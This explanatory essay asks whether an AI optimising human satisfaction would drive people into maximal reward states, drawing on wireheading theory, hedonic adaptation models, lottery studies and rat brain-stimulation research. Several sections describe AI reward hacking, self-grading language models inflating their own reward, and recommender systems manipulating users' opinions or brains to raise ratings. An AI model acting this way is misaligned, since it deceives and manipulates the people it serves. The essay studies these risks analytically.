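# Whether an AI that optimises human satisfaction would induce maximal reward states

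## What would it mean for an AI to optimise human satisfaction?

An AI system optimises human satisfaction when it chooses actions to maximise some measure of people's satisfaction, meaning how well their lives go by their own standards. Suppose a personal assistant asks its user each evening to rate how happy her day was from 0 to 10, and its training reinforces whatever it did before a high rating. At first it can do little more than organise her calendar and suggest films. Later it manages her money, screens her messages, orders her medication and advises her on changing jobs. Each new power gives it more ways to improve her life, but also more ways to raise her ratings without improving it. It could persuade her to expect less, so that she rates an ordinary day 9. If it could alter her brain chemistry, it could make her feel happy whatever happened to her.

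Hibbard proposed in 2001 that an AI should learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and reinforce its own behaviour accordingly. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) warns that such a system might alter people so that they express more happiness. Nick Bostrom calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation, in which the AI does what its makers asked but in a way they did not intend. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of an AI that is told to make people smile and manipulates their facial muscles. If its makers forbid that, the AI can stimulate the part of the brain that controls the muscles. If they ask for happiness instead, the AI might put electrodes in people's pleasure centres and leave them on a permanent "bliss loop", according to an essay from IEET, a technology-ethics institute. These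 are thought experiments, and they assume an AI with the power to do such things.

### Reward, objective and proxy

In machine learning, reward is the number that training pushes a system to increase. Neuroscientists use the word for whatever an animal will work to obtain. The objective is the quantity the system maximises, usually reward added up over time. If the assistant's objective is the sum of a year's evening ratings out of 10, the highest possible total is 3,650. If good service earns honest ratings that average 7, the total is 2,555, which is 1,095 points below the maximum.

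The builders of such an assistant want the user's life to go well, and they use ratings as a measurable proxy for that. Proxies tend to track the goal less well once someone optimises for them. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) gives the example of schools, where teachers teach to the test once test scores become the target, and the scores stop reflecting the quality of the education.

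*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) formalises this gap by separating the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the system receives. In the paper's running example, an agent on a grid gains a point for each diamond it pushes into a goal area and loses one for each rock. The agent could do this task or change the scoring rule, and a standard learning system maximises the observed reward either way.

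Designers cannot write down the intended reward for human well-being. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses the symbol R* for a person's true well-being over a stretch of life and treats it as unobservable, so a system can only estimate it from behaviour, feedback and language. *Happiness*, a section of an AI safety textbook, describes a model that learned from people's ratings of written scenarios and can score new ones. The section's example of a bad score is −6, for touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a plugged-in charger, a challenge that Amazon's Alexa once suggested to a ten-year-old. Such a model would catch blunders before they happen, but it still predicts how people would rate a description, so its scores are a proxy for well-being.

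A system also cannot simply work out from experience which of the two goals its makers meant. Suppose the assistant receives a 9 after arranging a good birthday. That fits equally well with the hypothesis that the goal is a happy user and the hypothesis that the goal is a 9 in the database. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* analyses an idealised agent in this position and concludes that no observation can refute the second hypothesis.

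### Four measures that can disagree

"Satisfaction" covers at least four things one might measure. Momentary pleasure is how good a person feels at the time. Life evaluation is the person's judgement of their life as a whole. Preference fulfilment is how far the world matches what the person wants, whether or not they know it does. Expressed approval is what the person shows the system, such as a rating, a thumbs-up, or a choice of one answer over another. Statisticians already distinguish feelings from life evaluation. The OECD's (2025) guidelines for national statistics offices add eudaimonia, the sense that one's activities are worthwhile and that one is competent and growing.

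Pleasure, life satisfaction, preference fulfilment and approval can all differ in a single evening. Suppose an assistant's user is studying for a nursing exam that she badly wants to pass. She is bored and tired, so her momentary pleasure is perhaps 3 out of 10, but she would rate her life as a whole at 8 because she is becoming a nurse. She is on course to pass, though she won't know that for another month. She gives the assistant a thumbs-down because it won't agree that one more night off will do no harm. An assistant that maximised her pleasure would put on a comedy, and one that maximised her approval would have agreed with her about the night off. An assistant that maximised preference fulfilment would keep her studying, unless it was easier to change her preference by persuading her that she didn't want to be a nurse.

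How to measure satisfaction is still an open question. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that today's assistants learn mostly from approval, because raters compare candidate answers and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. They also say that immediate satisfaction can be a misleading guide to well-being. A woman in labour can be in great pain and extremely happy, while someone scrolling through social media over snacks may enjoy it and know that it does them no good.

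Countries also rank differently depending on which measure of well-being is used. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin et al., 2026) ranks countries by asking people to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. Finland leads with an average of 7.76, all five Nordic countries are in the top ten, and Costa Rica is the only Latin American country there. The ranking for positive emotions, based on whether people laughed, enjoyed themselves or did something interesting the day before, has six Latin American countries in its top ten and one from Western Europe. National income predicts the ladder score but has no significant relation to positive emotions. *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* reports a similar contrast among individuals, with income strongly related to life evaluation but hardly related to experienced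 well-being. These are correlations, but an AI advising a government would have a much stronger case for economic growth if its objective were the ladder score than if it were positive emotions.

One could blend the measures into a single score. *Positive Alignment* (2026) warns against treating well-being as one objective to maximise, arguing that people should direct their own lives. A simpler problem is that a blend needs weights, and the weights would determine what the assistant does with the nursing student tonight.

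### Wireheading, and whose signal it raises

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a bar. The term wireheading comes from this experiment and now means raising a reward signal directly instead of bringing about what the signal was meant to track. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, illustrates this with a counter in an agent's head that registers how satisfied the agent is. Something turns the counter up directly, while the agent's goals remain unmet.

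The AI may inflate its own reward counter. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, draws an exact parallel between the rat and a learning system that acts to increase its observed reward. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, includes a grid world where one tile lets the agent alter its sensors so that every later reward reads about 10^16, far more than it can get anywhere else on the grid. The assistant would be doing the same if it wrote a 10 into the log each evening and ignored the user.

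The counter may instead belong to a person. The log is then accurate, since the user really does answer 10, but she does so because the assistant has drugged her, stimulated her brain or changed what she cares about. This second worry is the main one for an AI that optimises human satisfaction.

Ordinary reward hacking involves neither kind of interference. Suppose the user rates days of light entertainment highly, and the assistant fills her week with them while her tax return goes unfiled. The assistant has exploited the fact that her ratings were always a poor guide to her interests, without changing what the ratings mean.

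Writers do not agree on terminology. Everitt and colleagues use "reward tampering" to mean a system's interference with the process that produces its reward, and exclude "gaming" a badly chosen reward. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves "wireheading" for interference with the signal that enters the learning algorithm, so fooling the sensors does not count. Alignment Forum's *Wireheading* allows a much broader sense, which covers any method of producing a good feeling that fails to realise what people value.

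Whether a system tampers with its reward function or with its user affects which remedies work. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines systems that choose which articles to show people and earn reward from clicks. It defines user tampering as manipulating a user's opinions so that the user will click more. This changes the user but leaves the reward function intact, since it only counts clicks. Several known remedies for reward-function tampering require that a person's hidden preferences leave no trace in what the system observes next. These remedies do not carry over to recommenders, which learn from those traces.

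Kasirzadeh and Evans also ran a simulation. In each session, their learning algorithm recommended thirty articles to one of five artificial users, choosing each article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. With left-wing users, it took roughly the first quarter of the session to learn their leanings. It then recommended mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked but which hardened their left-wing views. Afterwards it recommended left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. The algorithm exploited every user in this way except the centrist. The researchers had built this backlash into the artificial users, so the result shows that a learning algorithm will find and exploit such a backlash where it exists, but not how strong the backlash is in real people.

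*Defining AI wireheading* proposes a general test that bears on where wireheading a person begins. An AI is wireheading if it takes over some narrow channel that was supposed to measure its goal, instead of moving towards the goal. The essay's example is an AI that earns reward for raising air pressure. If it builds small pressurised domes around the world's barometers, it is wireheading. If it floods the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the result is a disaster but not a clear case of wireheading, because the pressure really does rise. There is no sharp line between the two cases, because the domes can grow and merge.

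The test runs into a deeper problem when applied to people, because it depends on whether pleasure is the goal or only a measure of it. Stimulating a user's brain with an electrode to produce pleasure is wireheading if the designers wanted her to have a good life and used her feelings as an indicator of it, but not if pleasure was all they wanted. No definition can settle which goal is right, because that is a disagreement about what is good for people.

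Milder influence is even harder to classify. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) describes interventions ranging from manipulative advertising to propaganda, drug injections and coercive brain surgery. After the advertising, a naive system concludes from people's purchases that they like the product. After any of these interventions, one can describe the person as rationally pursuing new wants, or as someone whose wants the AI has overridden. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) proposes comparing how a person's evaluations develop with how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing, and counting any difference as influence. A good teacher also influences people by this standard, so it doesn't show whether the influence is objectionable.

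### The maximal reward state and three claims about it

A maximal reward state is a condition in which a person's satisfaction, on whichever measure the AI optimises, stays at or near its upper limit. What this requires depends on the measure. For momentary pleasure, nearly all of a person's waking moments would have to be close to the top. *Happiness* cites an estimate by the psychologist Paul Bloom that a seventy-year life contains about half a billion such moments, each lasting three seconds. For expressed approval, the user would only have to press the thumbs-up every evening, however she felt. For preference fulfilment, a person could reach the state by wanting only what she already has. The definition is demanding because the satisfaction has to last. Many people have a perfect evening, but even Finns average less than 8 on the 0-to-10 ladder used to measure life satisfaction.

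Three claims together make a maximal reward state look like the natural end point of optimising satisfaction. The insatiability claim is that human motivation makes satisfaction fade after each success, so an AI that serves people honestly can never keep them maximally satisfied. The shortcut claim is that a powerful enough optimiser would therefore act on people's brains, expectations or preferences instead of improving their lives. The pursuit claim is that people in the resulting state would lose something, because pursuing a goal matters apart from the satisfaction of reaching it.

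*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) considers a system whose reward at each step cannot exceed 1. Honest work earns at most r, which is below 1, while a manipulating action, available at every step, earns exactly 1. Each step into the future multiplies the weight of a reward by γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Manipulating for ever is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can do better. One honest step followed by the best possible future is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, so manipulation is better at every step, however far ahead the system looks. For the assistant whose user averages 7 out of 10, the difference is 0.3 a day. If people are insatiable, r never reaches 1 and manipulation always keeps its advantage.

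Africa and Ting tested the idea on two small language models that graded their own work and received the grades as reward. On a summarising task, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries was near 0.05. Quality was about 0.20 when the grades came from outside the model. Some of the gap between reward and quality was ordinary overconfidence, since self-grades on this task exceeded measured quality by about 0.55 even when they had no effect on reward, compared with 0.92 when they did. These models only had to write down a high number to get a high reward. The same calculation applies to manipulating a person only if the manipulation always works, is always available and has no downside.

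Each of the three claims could be true without the others. Even if people are insatiable, an AI might not take the shortcut, either because its designers chose an objective that rules it out or because training on reward does not produce systems that seek reward. AISafety.info notes that proponents of shard theory, an account of how training shapes a system's values, think an AI is unlikely to wirehead itself. An AI could still have reason to take the shortcut if people were not insatiable, because illness, bereavement and the assistant's own mistakes would keep r below 1 even for a user whose contentment never faded. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro's version of the argument, which Alignment Forum summarises, rests only on the claim that corrupting the subsystems with which people register value is much easier than giving them what they value.

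Whether the pursuit claim is true does not depend on AI. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* describes an offer of maximal pleasure for the rest of a very long life, from a machine that nobody could interrupt, and reports that most people decline. They may be right to decline for reasons unrelated to pursuit. *Happiness* lists friendship, knowledge and autonomy among the things that might be good for a person besides pleasure, and an AI that put someone on a bliss loop could destroy all three. On that view, a woman who had finished everything she set out to do, and was content to talk with her friends, would be missing nothing.

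## Why does satisfaction fade after people get what they want?

Hedonic adaptation is the return of felt happiness towards its earlier level after a lasting change in circumstances. A student who passes her nursing exam may be elated for weeks. A year later she is used to the job, and her mood depends on whether that day's shift went better or worse than usual. Psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell wrote about this pattern in 1971. It became known as the hedonic treadmill because people keep improving their lives but seem to stay about as happy as before.

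The claim that people are insatiable needs more support than the observation that they often adapt. If satisfaction faded only out of habit, an attentive assistant might find a way around it. The fading would be much harder to get around if human motivation depended on it, and both economists and computer scientists have given reasons why it might.

### A happiness scale that keeps moving

*Evolutionary Efficiency and Mean Reversion in Happiness*, by the economists Rayo and Becker (2004), compares natural selection to an employer and happiness to wages. The employer wants output, meaning food, health, mates and whatever else helped our ancestors to reproduce. It can't prescribe what a person should do each morning, because the best choice depends on where the fruit is that day. It can only set in advance how happy each result will make her. The employer stands for a long process of trial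 and error, in which people with more effective happiness scales left more descendants.

Suppose a forager gathers y = m + z pieces of fruit in a day, where m is the harvest she can expect from her effort and z is luck, which averages zero and is more often small than large. The harvest gives her happiness V(y). The model's central assumption is that V must lie between 0 and 1, because a brain can produce only so much joy or misery. She chooses the effort that maximises her average happiness minus the burden of the effort. Rayo and Becker ask which function V would make her work hardest.

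Let g be the bell-shaped curve that gives the likelihood of each amount of luck. Her average happiness is then ∫V(y)g(y − m)dy, and she has a strong reason to work if this average rises sharply with m. Its rate of change is ∫V(y)[−g′(y − m)]dy, where g′ is the slope of the curve. The term in square brackets is negative below the expected harvest, where the curve is rising, and positive above it, where the curve is falling. Since V has to stay between 0 and 1, the integral is largest when V is 0 below the expected harvest and 1 above it. The best happiness scale is therefore a single step, which makes her as happy as she can be with any harvest larger than expected and as unhappy as she can be with any smaller one, regardless of the size of the surprise.

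Suppose she expects 100 pieces of fruit and her daily haul is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. If she slacks off enough to lose one piece a day on average, her chance of reaching 100 drops from 50% to about 46%, and with the step her average happiness drops by 0.04. On a fixed scale that ran evenly from 0 for an empty basket to 1 for 200 pieces, it would drop by only 0.005. The step therefore gives her eight times the incentive from the same range of happiness.

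The expected harvest is her reference point, the level that determines whether a new result feels good or bad. Her average happiness equals her chance of beating it, which is 0.5 if good and bad luck are equally likely.

If her ability then doubles, she brings home about 200 pieces instead of 100. On the first day she still expects 100, so she easily beats her reference point and her happiness is 1. In Rayo and Becker's simplest model of habit, luck and talent carry over from one day to the next, so the best forecast of today's harvest is yesterday's. Her reference point on the second day is therefore about 200. She has an even chance of beating it, and her average happiness returns to 0.5, the same as if her ability had not changed or had increased tenfold.

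In the model, the reference point can also adjust more slowly, by averaging over a longer past. If she compares each day with the average of the previous four, her reference point climbs from 100 to 125, 150, 175 and then 200. Her happiness depends only on whether a day beats the reference point, not by how much, so she is happy on almost every one of the first four days. On the fifth, her odds of being happy are even again.

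In this model the forager reaches the top of her satisfaction scale on half the days of her life, but the satisfaction doesn't last, and getting better at gathering fruit doesn't make it last longer.

Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, derive the same step from different assumptions. They drop the cost of effort and assume instead that a person can't tell two options apart when the difference in expected happiness is very small. This limit matters only because happiness is also bounded, since an unbounded scale could stretch until every difference was noticeable. The bounds would likewise be harmless if people could detect any difference, however slight. With both constraints, selection favours a scale that is steep over the range of outcomes at stake in current decisions. They compare this to the eye, whose pupil opens in the dark to make small differences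 in brightness visible. There is some physical evidence for the bounds. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, cite experiments in which neurons in the brain's pleasure centres fire faster as electrical stimulation increases, until further stimulation has no effect.

The all-or-nothing step is the least realistic part of the model, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Rayo and Becker get smooth S-shaped curves if extreme feelings strain the body, and a more gradual slope if people know things about their surroundings that a happiness scale can't reflect. In those versions, a big success feels better than a small one, but the reference point still moves.

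How the reference point moves matters more. Suppose the forager's harvest grows by 30 pieces every day. If her reference point is yesterday's harvest, she beats it almost every day and can stay near the top of her scale for as long as the growth continues. If it is the best available forecast, she soon comes to expect the extra 30 and returns to 0.5. Similarly, Rayo and Becker argue that a tax policy that made incomes rise steadily over people's lives might raise long-term happiness if people compare their income with what they earned before, but not if they compare it with a forecast, because they would come to expect the increases. The model doesn't determine which comparison people make, but an AI optimising satisfaction would have a reason to find out if it could set the pace of improvement or influence what people expect.

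Other people's success can also move the reference point. If a good season helps everyone, a large harvest is weak evidence of the forager's own effort, so a well-designed scale sets her reference point at yesterday's harvest plus the change in her neighbours' average. Suppose she goes from 100 pieces to 110 while the average goes from 100 to 120. She is unhappy despite having more, because her reference point is now 120. If nothing changes the next day, her reference point drops to 110 and the envy passes. In this model, an AI that improved everyone's life equally would not make anybody happier, even for a day.

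People also fail to anticipate adaptation. Robson and Samuelson describe surveys in which people expected to be much happier in California, mainly because of the weather, although those who live there are no happier than anyone else. They argue that selection would favour this mistake. A satisfaction scale that resets after someone moves helps her make later choices. But if she foresaw the reset when deciding whether to move, she would discount advantages that still matter for survival and reproduction after she stops noticing them. On this account, people's forecasts of what will satisfy them are systematically unreliable, which is a problem for an AI that learns what to provide by asking them.

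This argument about design shows that a moving reference point would have been useful to hunter-gatherers. Rayo and Becker say the argument applies today only to the extent that people still have the same innate machinery.

### Happiness as a prediction error

Reward prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected. Many learning systems rely on this error to determine how much to correct their expectations. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) proposes defining happiness as this error for a system that learns from reward.

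Suppose the user of an AI assistant expects evenings worth 5, and the assistant starts arranging evenings worth 10. The error is the gap between what she got and what she expected. Her learning rate is one half, so after each evening her expectation rises by half the error. The first error is 10 − 5 = 5, which raises her expectation to 7.5. The second is 2.5, which raises it to 8.75. The third is 1.25, and the errors keep shrinking towards zero. After a week the error is below 0.1, although the evenings are still worth 10.

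The errors add up to 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10. Each error changes her expectation by half the size of the error, so the total error over any period is the change in her expectation divided by the learning rate, here (10 − 5)/0.5. If no evening can be worth more than 10, her expectation can't rise above 10, so she can never accumulate more than 10 units of this kind of happiness, however long the assistant serves her. Over a year of perfect evenings, that averages less than 0.03 an evening. If the assistant later goes back to evenings worth 5, she gets errors of −5, −2.5, −1.25 and so on, which add up to −10 and cancel the gain.

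Daswani and Leike's full definition includes news about the future. Happiness is r + γV(next) − V(now), where r is the reward just received, V is the agent's estimate of all the reward still to come, and γ discounts later rewards. They give the example of Mary, who is on a plane and has just received a free drink when she hears that the engines have failed. The drink is better than she expected, but her estimate of future reward falls sharply, so overall she is unhappy. If she had been sure all along that the plane would crash, the announcement would change little and she could be pleased about the drink.

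Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its world has an average happiness of zero. If the agent's estimates are correct, V(now) is by definition the average of r + γV(next), so the difference between them, which is the agent's happiness, averages zero. Good luck can still make the agent happy for a moment, but bad luck cancels it out over time. An agent could avoid this result by not learning. If it fixed its estimates below the worst possible outcome, every step would be a pleasant surprise, but they point out that such an agent wouldn't act sensibly.

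The result depends heavily on the definition. Daswani and Leike equate pleasure with reward and treat happiness as something else, so the user in the example has 10 units of pleasure every evening and almost no happiness. An AI built to maximise her pleasure would be succeeding even though she was barely happy. *Frustration due to reward prediction error*, a book chapter on suffering and machine learning, calls any agent built to maximise reward insatiable, since no amount is ever enough for it. Here too the definition matters, because "insatiable" describes what the agent keeps seeking and would apply even if every reward felt as good as the first. The chapter also notes that brief changes in dopamine encode the prediction error in mammals, while other brain chemicals probably produce most of the feeling of pleasure, so wanting a thing and liking it can occur separately.

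Daswani and Leike tested their definition on data from 18,420 players of a smartphone game. In each of 30 rounds, players chose between a sure number of points and a gamble, and they rated their happiness every two or three rounds. Happiness calculated from prediction errors, as Daswani and Leike define it, had an average correlation of 0.56 with these ratings. A rival model in which happiness depends only on accumulated reward did slightly better, at 0.59. When Daswani and Leike let losses count for more than gains, the correlation for their definition rose to 0.60. They call the test inconclusive because the average reward per round was close to zero, and when people expect roughly zero, the reward and the surprise are nearly equal.

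The neuroscientist Robb Rutledge and his colleagues, who built the game, had fitted their own model. *Between Pleasure and Contentment* (Gao and Edelman, 2016) describes momentary happiness in this model as a baseline plus three weighted sums: one each for sure payments, the expected value of chosen gambles, and prediction errors. Recent rounds count most. Daswani and Leike give the weights as 0.52, 0.35 and 0.8 respectively. Prediction errors, which measure surprise, have the largest weight, but the other two weights are well above zero. A sure payment is no surprise when it arrives, although an unusually generous offer may itself be a pleasant surprise. Taken at face value, the weights mean that a dependable stream of good things keeps contributing to mood, but a game of 30 rounds can't show whether it would still do so after several years.

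### What a learner gains from being dissatisfied

If fading has a function, learners whose satisfaction fades should do better than learners whose satisfaction doesn't. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan tested this with simulated agents in *The pursuit of happiness*. They scored each agent by how much objective reward it collected, but could choose what the agent itself experienced as reward. The experienced reward was a weighted sum of three parts. The first was the objective reward, r. The second was r minus the value the agent had learned to expect from that action, which represents adaptation. The third was r minus a fixed aspiration level, which represents comparison with a standard. The researchers then searched for the weights and aspiration level that led agents to collect the most objective reward.

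The agents moved around a 7-by-7 grid with walls, a food square worth 1, poison squares worth −1, and traps that were hard to leave. The table gives the average objective reward over a lifetime that Dubey and colleagues report for the best agent of each type.

| World | Reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put and the agent can stay with it (2,500 steps) | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
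| Agent moves to a random square after each meal (12,500 steps) | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps (5,000 steps) | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparing rewards with an aspiration level helps an agent find food because it makes familiar, empty places unpleasant. Dubey and colleagues show this in a corridor of four squares with food at the far end. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 experiences a reward of −0.95 on an empty square, so it soon prefers any square it hasn't tried. An agent that experiences only the objective reward gets 0 on every empty square and wanders back and forth until it happens on the food.

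Adaptation by itself does little when the food stays in one place, but it helps when the world changes. An agent that experiences the full reward at every meal comes to value the food square at about 100, and when the food moves, it waits there for a long time while that value slowly declines. An agent with both expectation and comparison values the same square at about 1, so when the food moves, it is disappointed immediately and looks elsewhere.

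This gain has a drawback if, as the researchers assume, an agent's happiness is the reward it experiences. Agents with very low aspirations were happy but collected little, because they were content with empty squares. The agents that collected most tended to be moderately unhappy. This is partly arithmetic, since subtracting a positive aspiration level from every reward lowers it. Fading also doesn't affect every dissatisfied agent. The comparison-only agent in the corridor gets 0.05 each time it eats, for as long as it stays.

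Comparison could also do harm. On a larger grid of 13 by 13 squares, where food was harder to find, the comparison-only agent still collected more than the agents without comparison, but it eventually learned to avoid its food by taking detours, because every meal sent it back to squares it had come to dislike. Adding expectation raised its total from 103 to 130, because an agent that already expects a square to be bad is less disappointed by it. In another task, agents repeatedly chose among ten options with random payouts. When all ten were nearly equally good, the agents with aspirations collected about 4,790, the same as the agent without any, but were less happy throughout. When the payouts drifted constantly, an agent with a fixed aspiration collected 30,880, less than the 32,220 of the agent with none. An agent whose aspiration rose at every step collected the most, 34,609, but became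 steadily more dissatisfied.

The simulations support a modest version of the evolutionary story, in which dissatisfaction helps a simple learner that explores mostly at random but a more sophisticated learner may not need it. In a version of the ten-option task with fixed payouts, Dubey and colleagues included a standard algorithm that tracks how uncertain it is about each option. Without any dissatisfaction, it collected 4,876, compared with 4,796 for the best agent with aspirations. However, that algorithm isn't designed for changing payouts. Agents with aspirations outperformed it after a sudden change, and the agent with the rising aspiration outperformed it when payouts drifted constantly. Fading satisfaction may therefore be a simple solution that evolution happened to find, and other minds could be capable without it.

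Gao and Edelman's simulations show that selection can also favour feelings that last. In each generation, 400 foraging agents reproduced according to how much food they found, and the agents varied in how far back their longer-term happiness reached. Agents with a longer memory for past happiness left more descendants when food was scarce, but memory made no difference when food was plentiful. These agents couldn't learn, so the result doesn't refute the case for adaptation.

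### Does it fade in people?

In the strong form of the hedonic treadmill, people adapt completely. Daswani and Leike cite studies of lottery winners, accident victims and people who experienced paralysis, marriage, divorce or the birth of children, and say that in most cases happiness returned to its baseline after a time. They add that a pure error theory can't explain why people have different baselines. *Hedonic Capital*, an economics paper, likewise describes people as recovering from bad events and getting used to good ones.

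Such studies are hard to interpret without a good comparison group, since people who marry or divorce differ from those who don't. A lottery comes close to an experiment. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw and analysed 3,362 responses. They compared players whose prizes differed only by chance. In one lottery, for example, they matched each big winner with non-winners of the same sex and year of birth who had held the same number of tickets. They published their analysis plan before seeing the answers, and the letter sent with the survey didn't mention lotteries.

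Lindqvist and colleagues found that each $100,000 won in the lottery, after tax, raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, with no sign that the effect was smaller for people who had won longer ago. Earlier work on the same lotteries had found that winners spend their money slowly, so most of them still had some of it. This is strong evidence against complete adaptation, at least for wealth and for this measure. It doesn't show how much winners adapted in the first five years, because nobody in the sample was surveyed that soon after winning.

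The effect on feelings was weaker. Happiness, from a question about how happy people were "all things considered", rose by 0.016 standard deviations per $100,000. An index of mental health, based on how often people had experienced various good and bad feelings in the previous two weeks, rose by 0.013. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, and both are significantly smaller than the effect on life satisfaction. The gap between happiness and life satisfaction narrowed when the researchers left out the largest prizes. The winners' joy may have faded while their judgement of their lives did not, or the money may have had little effect on their everyday mood from the start. The survey can't show which, because nobody measured these winners' feelings in the weeks after the draw.

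Satisfaction with personal finances rose most, by 0.067 standard deviations. When Lindqvist and colleagues controlled for financial satisfaction, the effect of winning on overall life satisfaction shrank by 73%. Winners asked about their lives as a whole may have thought of their bank balance and correctly judged that it was still better than it would have been without the win, and there is no particular reason for that judgement to fade.

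The lottery result also doesn't necessarily apply to other changes. Money has many uses and can keep solving new problems for years. People may well adapt faster to a better view from the window, which can't do that.

### Which kinds of satisfaction stay out of reach?

People do reach the top of the scale for momentary pleasure, and the forager in Rayo and Becker's model does so every other day, so it is wrong to say that satisfaction is never fully attained. A more defensible claim is that better circumstances can't keep a person there. If so, an AI can't raise average pleasure to the maximum by improving its service, because the forager's average stays at 0.5 however large her harvest. The theory is strongest for momentary pleasure, but the evidence from people is limited. Results from the smartphone game suggest that mood depends on more than surprise, and the lottery survey's questions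 covered the past two weeks or happiness in general, not the present moment.

Gains in life evaluation seem to fade much less, but the average is still far from the maximum. The Swedish respondents rated their life satisfaction at 7.21 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.93, so $100,000 raised it by about 0.07 of a point. At that rate, raising the average to 10 would take about $3.9 million per person. The true figure is almost certainly higher, since few prizes in the study exceeded $1 million and each extra dollar probably matters less than the one before. An AI that maximised life evaluation honestly could keep making progress, but this would be expensive, and money does little about illness or loneliness.

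Preference fulfilment doesn't fade in the same way. A woman who wanted to become a nurse and became one has what she wanted, whether or not it still excites her. But she may start to want something else, such as running the ward. Dubey and colleagues' agent with the rising aspiration is a pure case of this problem, since it collects more than any of the other agents yet falls further behind its own standard. Some people do decide that they have enough, but whether human wants multiply like this without limit is a separate empirical question that can't be answered from the prediction errors or the lottery survey.

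People's ratings of a service depend on what they compare it with. If the assistant's user compares each evening with the ones she has grown used to, she will rate an improvement highly for a while and then return to ordinary ratings, as in the series 5, 2.5, 1.25. If she compares it with her life before the assistant, as the lottery winners may have done with their bank balances, her ratings could stay high for years. The designers' wording of the evening question could decide which comparison she makes, and therefore how insatiable she appears. "How was today?" invites comparison with recent evenings, while "How is your life these days?" invites comparison with her life before the assistant.

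## Can a brain be kept in a state of maximal reward?

Better circumstances can't keep a person's pleasure at its maximum if her expectations soon catch up with them. An AI might therefore try to act on her brain directly, with electrodes or drugs. Rats will work for some kinds of brain stimulation for months without slowing down. This suggests that a maximal reward state could last, but only weakly, because an animal can work hard for something it doesn't much enjoy. Most patients who have had similar devices described something less than bliss.

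### How hard and how long will rats work for stimulation?

The experiment that gave wireheading its name began when James Olds gave a rat brief electric shocks to the brain as it explored. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to wherever it had received the last shock. He and Peter Milner then published *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), which reported that rats would press a bar to stimulate their own brains. Psychologists at the time equated reinforcement with reward and reward with pleasure, according to SSIB's *Ingestive Classics*, a history of research on eating and drinking. A rat that kept pressing the bar therefore seemed to be enjoying itself.

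*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes the experiments that followed. Each press of a pedal sent a weak current through the tip of a wire in the rat's brain for at most half a second, and the rat had to let go and press again to get more. When the pedal did nothing, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the only opening in the box, and no more than about five times an hour after that. When the current reached a rewarding site, they pressed at least 200 times in the first hour.

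The effect depends heavily on where the electrode is placed. In an early experiment with 76 electrodes scattered through the rats' brains, 36 led the animals to seek the current, 11 led them to avoid it and 29 made no difference. Rates reached 7,000 presses an hour in one part of the midbrain and were often near 5,000 at the back of the hypothalamus, which helps to control hunger and other drives. At the front of the forebrain, they were only about 200.

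Olds also measured how much pain rats would endure for brain stimulation. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, but then had to cross an electrified grid to a second lever to get more. Olds raised the shock until the rat stopped crossing. Well-fed rats endured far more pain for stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal. Rats also hurried through a maze for stimulation before they had received any that day. Their first run took over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth, so they weren't just acting on a compulsion that took hold once the current had started.

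Whether the effect wears off also depends on where the electrode is. Rats that had the pedal for an hour a day usually kept pressing at the same rate for as many months as Olds tested them. With the pedal available around the clock, a rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then went on at the same rate. A rat with an electrode in the forebrain pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had the pedal for one hour or all 24, which Olds took to be real satiation.

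Olds's continuous tests lasted at most 48 hours, so they don't support the popular story that the rats press until they starve. The story does have some basis, because rats will pursue stimulation in preference to food and water, according to Pallikaras and Shizgal's (2022) review of self-stimulation and depression, *Dopamine and Beyond*. A rat with that preference could starve if it could eat only while the lever was working, but it would be in much less danger if it could also eat at other times. The preference isn't universal. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017) offered rats a choice between stimulation and sugar pellets, and the rats either clearly preferred the sugar or had no preference.

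Rats don't always choose the strongest brain stimulation available. Stein and Ray (1959) gave two rats a pair of levers that both delivered stimulation, but one made the next dose slightly stronger and the other made it slightly weaker. Both rats switched back and forth for hours and kept the current within a fairly narrow range. One possible reason is that a stronger current spreads further, into nearby tissue where stimulation is unpleasant. Olds found places in the middle of the hypothalamus where rats pressed less as he raised the current, apparently for this reason.

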